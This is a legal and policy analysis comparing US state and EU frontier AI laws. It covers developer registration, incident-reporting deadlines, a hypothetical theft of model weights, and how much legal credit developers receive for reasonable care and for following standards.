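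*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the office's main powers. The office can write regulations, including ones that add reporting and publication duties, and share the information it receives with other agencies. From January 2028 it must report to the governor and legislature on critical safety incidents, using anonymised and combined information. The attorney general brings enforcement cases, but the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one.

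The statement identifies the large developer, its business names and its offices. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. Financial regulators routinely ask for this information to learn who controls a bank. A frontier developer's list could reveal a foreign government's stake, but it wouldn't show what the developer's models can do. China's algorithm filing, by contrast, includes details of the algorithm itself.

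Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the office opened registration on 10 November 2026. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act a week after registration opened.

### Filing in Illinois, fees and the EU database

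Illinois copied much of New York's filing duty, including the ownership questions and the daily fine, but put its emergency management agency in charge. A large developer must name three contacts for the agency and renew its statement every year, rather than every two years as in New York. The agency will publish a list of developers that have filed.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the act gives the agency no safety grounds for refusing a statement. A developer that went a year without the required statement would owe $365,000 in daily fines, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The attorney general could also seek the act's ordinary penalties.

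Both states charge large developers for the cost of oversight, much as New York's financial regulator already charges banks and insurers. In Illinois, each developer pays a "pro rata share" of the estimated cost, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The act doesn't specify equal shares, so the agency might charge by revenue instead.

The EU's database of high-risk systems registers products more than companies. Once the high-risk rules apply, the developer of a system listed in Annex III will have to register it before putting it on the market. The entry must describe the system's intended purpose, the information it uses and how it works, and in most cases must include instructions for use. Public bodies must also register their own use of such systems. Most of the database will be public, but entries for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section, and those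 for critical infrastructure will go into national registers.

A job applicant could look up her prospective employer's hiring software in this database, although private employers don't have to register that they use it. The database relies on each system having a purpose to list. The AI Act uses a different procedure for general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. In New York and Illinois, the filing identifies the company, and the transparency reports describe its models.

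### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Reporting deadlines are older than either body of AI law. Under the GDPR, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms also allows 72 hours. Under US federal rules, banks have 36 hours to report a serious breach, as Pape noted in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026).

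| Rule | What the organisation must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| New York financial cybersecurity rule | Incidents such as ransomware, or likely material harm to operations | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
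| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Frontier office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three state frontier laws | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
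| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

New York's 72-hour deadline for frontier incident reports matches the one in its financial rule, but probably not because the office receiving the reports is part of the financial regulator. The RAISE Act already had this deadline when the reports were to go to the attorney general, and California's SB 1047 had it earlier still. Both bills may have followed data-breach law, where 72 hours was already common, but the shared number alone does not prove it.

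The EU Code's deadlines have a clearer origin. Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days for developers of high-risk systems, and the Code applies the same three periods to very similar events. EU medical device law had used the same periods since 2017. The Code added a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. By comparison, Colorado's repealed 2024 law would have given deployers 90 days to tell the attorney general after discovering that their system had discriminated.

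### One theft of model weights

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that thieves have copied the weights of a closed frontier model. The developer sells access to the model in the United States and the EU, and has signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Nobody has been hurt so far.

Under the EU Code, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report by Saturday. It must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

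Under the California, New York and Illinois statutes, a developer has to report stolen model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule does not require a report of other thefts either, because it applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent danger, and a theft that has injured nobody is not yet such an incident. Read literally, the statutes would not require a report even if the thieves threatened to use the model against a hospital the next day.

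If the thieves carried out the threat and a patient died, the theft would become reportable. In New York and Illinois, the developer would have 72 hours to report it after learning enough to reasonably believe that the theft had led to the death. But the developer can't monitor a copy on somebody else's computers, so it might never learn of the link. If the thieves instead caused $200 million of damage and hurt nobody, no report would be due. Damage of $2 billion could count as harm from a catastrophic risk if the attack also met the rest of that definition.

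Data-breach law would apply only to part of the theft. If the thieves also took a file of European customers' names and passwords, the developer would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report that loss under the GDPR. The weights are a harder case because European data protection authorities have concluded that some models trained on personal data may still contain it. The developer would need to assess whether this one did. New York's financial rule would normally apply only to a bank or insurer that used the model, and only if the theft seriously affected that firm or triggered another duty to report.

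The developer could thus have to report the stolen passwords within three days but, in the United States, never have to report the stolen model. SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, took a similar approach. Like the injury requirement, a test based on increased risk would spare agencies reports about minor intrusions and so leave fewer documents for a spy to steal. But it would also alert the government while it might still help to find the thieves or warn hospitals.

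New York's office may be able to close part of this gap, since it can require additional reports by regulation. A developer could object that the office has no authority to change the legislature's definition of an incident. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can recommend that the legislature amend the statute, but the statute doesn't expressly let the agency add reporting duties itself.

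### What an examiner would need

A bank examiner can ask who checked a model, what they found and whether anyone acted on the findings, whatever the model does. The same questions make sense for a frontier model, because supervision doesn't depend on a fixed use or an identifiable victim.

Examinations are useful only if the examiner can get the evidence and understand it. Bank examiners can go into a bank and read its internal files, and the largest banks have examiners working with them year-round. The Illinois agency mostly receives documents that developers write, and the state's act gives it no right to inspect a model. New York's office also relies mainly on filings, though it could use its rulemaking power to ask for more. The embedded evaluators in California's AB 1 would be closer to bank examiners, but they would have to be experts in fields such as virology and computer security,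 and developers want to hire the same people.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a small agency recognise patterns across developers, but only among incidents that developers had reported to at least one state.

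Past outcomes are much harder to supply for catastrophes than for loans. Suppose a frontier developer estimates that its models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, but the true chance could be 1 in 50. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% if the developer is right and 82% if the higher figure is right. An examiner would therefore learn very little from ten such years about which figure was correct.

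SR 11-7's advice for models without outcome data is more useful here than back-testing. Anthropic followed a similar principle when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. An examiner could check whether a developer restricts a model when its tests are inconclusive, without estimating the probability of a disaster.

Regulators could also learn from near misses, such as stolen weights that nobody has yet misused or a safeguard that failed without causing harm. Near misses are far more common than catastrophes and could show which precautions fail most often. But apart from deception of the developer, the state laws require reports only after somebody has been hurt or the harm is catastrophic, so developers need not report most near misses.

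## Reasonable care and credit for following standards

Guidance such as SR 11-7 describes good practice without making it compulsory. Legislators can give such a document more legal weight by protecting companies that follow it. Four terms recur in laws of this kind:

- Reasonable care: the care that a sensible person would take in the same situation. A driver who texts at the wheel and hits a cyclist has not taken it.
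- Rebuttable presumption: a fact that a court assumes until the other side disproves it. Many courts presume that a driver who hits the car in front was careless.
- Affirmative defence: a reason that defeats a claim even if the accusation is true, and which the defendant must prove. Someone who admits throwing a punch can plead self-defence.
- Safe harbour: legal protection for following a named standard. Under US copyright law, a website that promptly removes pirated uploads when the owner complains can avoid paying damages.

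### Colorado's 2024 design

Colorado's repealed act used all four. The Colorado General Assembly's text required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty covered only uses the developer intended and had contracted for.

In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had complied with its section of the act and any rules the attorney general had added. For an employer, compliance included running a risk management programme, assessing impact every year and offering appeals. Read literally, the clause was circular, because each section also contained the duty of care itself. The drafters probably meant that a company had to comply only with the section's other requirements. The attorney general could still rebut the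 presumption, for example by showing that managers knew their software was excluding Black applicants for no good reason and kept using it.

To use the affirmative defence, a company had to discover and fix the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review or user feedback that it had encouraged. Apart from that violation, it also had to comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The act named the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company could instead follow an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general designated.

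NIST published its framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide. It groups risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation choose its own tests and limits, so it is hard to tell whether a company has complied. Colorado's law also referred to the latest version of the framework, which let a federal agency change the effect of a state law. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, although Colorado was using the framework in a law against discrimination.

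The presumption and the defence, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* calls "strong safe harbors", offered protection only against the attorney general. A rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law would not have had to overcome either.

The 2026 replacement removed the duty of care and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The new text doesn't mention NIST. Instead of the defences, it gives companies 60 days to fix violations, a period they can lose if they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Unlike the old defence, which rewarded companies for finding their own mistakes, this period helps companies that wait for the attorney general to find them.

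The Colorado General Assembly's new text also provides that complying with the act is no defence under any other law. Courts will still need some idea of good practice to divide fault for discrimination between a developer and a deployer. Either company could offer the NIST framework as evidence, but the act gives it no special weight.

### From reasonable care to published promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have required frontier AI developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

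Each developer had to write a safety protocol that would satisfy this duty if it worked and that was precise enough for an outsider to check. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written and take reasonable care to adopt any other appropriate measures. A court judging its care would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals, but no single factor would have been decisive.

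The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains no duty of reasonable care. It mentions "due care" only in the opening findings, where legislators observe that safety will depend partly on developers taking it. A judge might use the findings to interpret the statute, but nobody can sue a developer for breaching them. Large developers must instead write, publish and comply with a framework. New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

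A published framework binds the company that wrote it. Privacy policies have worked similarly in the United States since the 1990s, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that breaks a public promise about its customers' data. The frontier AI laws go further by requiring companies to publish a framework.

SB 53 also prohibits statements by frontier developers that are materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A large developer may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

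Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no real help with biological weapons. The developer has broken the rule if its own tests showed otherwise, but not if it relied on careful tests that turned out to be wrong. If it sincerely believed the claim but had run no tests, the exception probably does not apply, because the statement was not reasonable. SB 53 thus keeps a form of reasonable care, but applies it to what developers say about their models, whereas SB 1047 would have applied it to how they build and release them.

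The Illinois General Assembly's text has the same rule, but a smaller developer that broke it would not face the act's main penalties, which apply only to large developers.

### How much the EU Code proves

In the EU, a developer can rely on the Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. However, the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Code serves until there is a harmonised European standard, which the EU's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Act gives developers that follow such a standard a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity.

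These rewards apply only to the developer's dealings with regulators. The EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so national courts will decide how much the Code matters when an injured person sues for negligence. New EU product liability rules, which cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, don't require a person injured by a defective product to prove carelessness.

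### SB 813's shrinking protection

California's SB 813 would originally have given developers much more protection. Under the 2025 version, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations would have certified AI models. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, developers would have had a presumption of reasonable care in civil lawsuits involving their certified models.

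An injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would not have reversed the burden of proof. It would mainly have given the certificate a fixed weight that she had to overcome, probably without having seen the tests it was based on.

| Version | What a developer could obtain | Effect when an injured person sues |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Certification by a private body | Court presumes reasonable care |
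| January 2026 | Certification by an independent verification organisation, which must ensure "heightened care" | No presumption among the listed provisions |
| Enacted September 2026 | An audit under a standard identified through the act | Audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim |

The Senate Rules Committee's analysis lists both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, among the opponents of the January version. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Without the presumption, a developer would have had little reason to seek a certificate.

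The enacted text, on GovBuddy, drops certification. The clause on lawsuits makes the fact of an audit relevant, so a developer can argue that hiring auditors shows reasonable care, and the injured person can ask why the developer ignored their advice. The act also creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. The clause on lawsuits will probably matter little before 2028, the deadline for the state to publish its criteria for auditors.

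### Equivalent federal rules

Another kind of credit lets a company satisfy a state law by following a federal one. California's version is narrow. Developers can in certain circumstances meet SB 53's duty to report incidents by following federal reporting laws or guidelines (DLA Piper, 2025).

Illinois extends the idea to its whole act but makes it harder to use. The state's emergency management agency must designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets these conditions:

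- Its standards for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. It need not require reports to Illinois.
- Its aim is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in an equivalent way.
- It requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.

A federal rule with a 48-hour reporting deadline could meet the first condition, but one with a 30-day deadline almost certainly could not. A developer that wants to use a designated rule declares this to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it complies with the federal rule, and any breach of the federal rule becomes a violation of the state act. If the agency designated voluntary federal guidance, the declaration would make that guidance binding on the developer.

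No federal rule appears to meet all the conditions yet. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, but their promise is voluntary, unlike the audits Illinois requires.

Colorado's 2024 act had similar clauses. It exempted systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, and it treated banks as compliant if their regulators examined them under equivalent guidance that required regular audits for discrimination. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because states often use such clauses to avoid duplicating federal rules.

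### Whether a settled standard exists

All these forms of credit depend on someone being able to say what good practice is. Employers can do this at least partly for discrimination, since they can calculate an impact ratio and compare it with a familiar, if disputed, benchmark.

Leading frontier developers follow many of the same practices, such as testing whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, setting capability thresholds and protecting model weights. They have not agreed on how high a threshold should be or which safeguards are enough. SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices" without naming any. California's agency must now convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

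*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules, argues that the state laws let developers revise their commitments at will and do not ensure that their frameworks are adequate. It also reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria, which would mean that the administration has not told developers what standard they must meet.

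Courts don't need a complete standard to judge negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documents such as the NIST framework can already influence American courts, which consider whether a practice was reasonable as well as whether it was common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that a storm warning could have saved.

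Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later expressed the comparison as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a more realistic test of a model costs $200,000 and might prevent a $1 billion catastrophe. If P is 1 in 1,000, the expected saving is $1 million and the developer should run the test. If P is 1 in 10,000, the saving is $100,000 and the formula does not require it. Nobody can currently estimate P well enough to choose between those figures.

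A court could therefore recognise gross carelessness in a frontier developer, such as running no tests for biological risk when every rival runs them, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a threshold of 60% should have been 50%. Kierans and colleagues also find gaps in the NIST framework. They draw on the Fukushima nuclear accident to argue that the framework should help companies avoid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts and require companies to record how they traded safety against other goals.

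### A weak framework and a serious harm

In this example, the earlier developer's framework requires extra safeguards only for models that score above 60% on a biology test. Its model scores 52%, so the developer releases it without them. Rivals run the test with scientific databases connected and set their thresholds at 45%. A criminal then connects the developer's model to such a database, makes a toxin with its help and kills 60 people.

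| Design | Case for the regulator | Lawsuit by victims' families |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 design, if it had covered catastrophic risk | Court presumes reasonable care if the developer completed the listed steps; the attorney general can rebut this with the rivals' tests | Presumption does not apply |
| SB 1047 | Attorney general can argue that the protocol was too weak, even though the developer followed it | Ordinary negligence law |
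| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts | No violation if the developer followed its framework, made no false statements and reported the deaths on time | Ordinary negligence law |
| EU Code of Practice | Commission can challenge the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, and can fine it | National negligence law or product liability |
| SB 813, early version | None from the certificate | Court presumes reasonable care if the model was certified |
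| SB 813, as enacted | None from the audit | Any audit under an identified standard counts as evidence |

Under the enacted state laws, the result depends heavily on what the developer knew. If its staff had seen the model score 70% with a database connected, a public claim that the model gave no serious help would have been false, and the good-faith exception would not apply. If they had never tested the model with the database, the developer might owe no penalty. The rule on false statements is therefore easier to enforce against a developer that hides a danger than against one that never looks for it.

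The families could do better in an ordinary lawsuit. The Illinois act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, so following the framework would not protect the developer from a negligence claim. The rivals' tests would be good evidence that a better precaution was available and affordable. Even if every rival had used the same weak test, the tugboat case suggests the families could still win. They would also have to show that the model's help contributed to the deaths, and rebut the argument that the criminal alone was responsible.

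### How much credit to give

The best argument for giving companies credit for following standards is that it counters the incentive Selbst described for them to avoid writing down dangers that a court could later ask about. Colorado's defence did this by allowing companies to seek protection based on their own testing.

Giving credit for following standards can also help the law keep up with technology. If a statute refers to the latest version of a standard, the legislature doesn't have to amend it each time testing methods improve. SB 813's author, Senator McNerney, wanted standards from independent experts who could adapt quickly, and its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, compared such standards to the accounting rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

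Kierans and colleagues suggest a larger reward, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators. Developers might accept strict federal certification in return for a similar cap. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do.

The main objection to giving frontier developers credit for following a standard is that they write much of it themselves. Fathom's comparison with accounting is weak on this point, because a company cannot write its own accounting rules. Outside certifiers would help only if they could resist the financial pressure that auditors also face. If the standard is poor, a presumption of reasonable care shifts part of the loss to injured people, who had no say in the standard.

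ARI would let developers contribute to standards, but a federal regulator would set them. Safety margins could rise over time but never fall. A company's federal compliance would also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, though states could still demand more.

While standards remain this unsettled, the enacted SB 813 gives about the right amount of credit. A court can consider a serious audit and still find that the developer was careless. But developers gain little certainty, so fewer may volunteer for audits.

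Rewarding companies that find their own mistakes requires less agreement about standards. A state could reduce the penalty for a developer that discovers a failed safeguard through its own testing, reports it and fixes it before anyone is hurt. Regulators would also hear about some near misses that developers don't have to report now.
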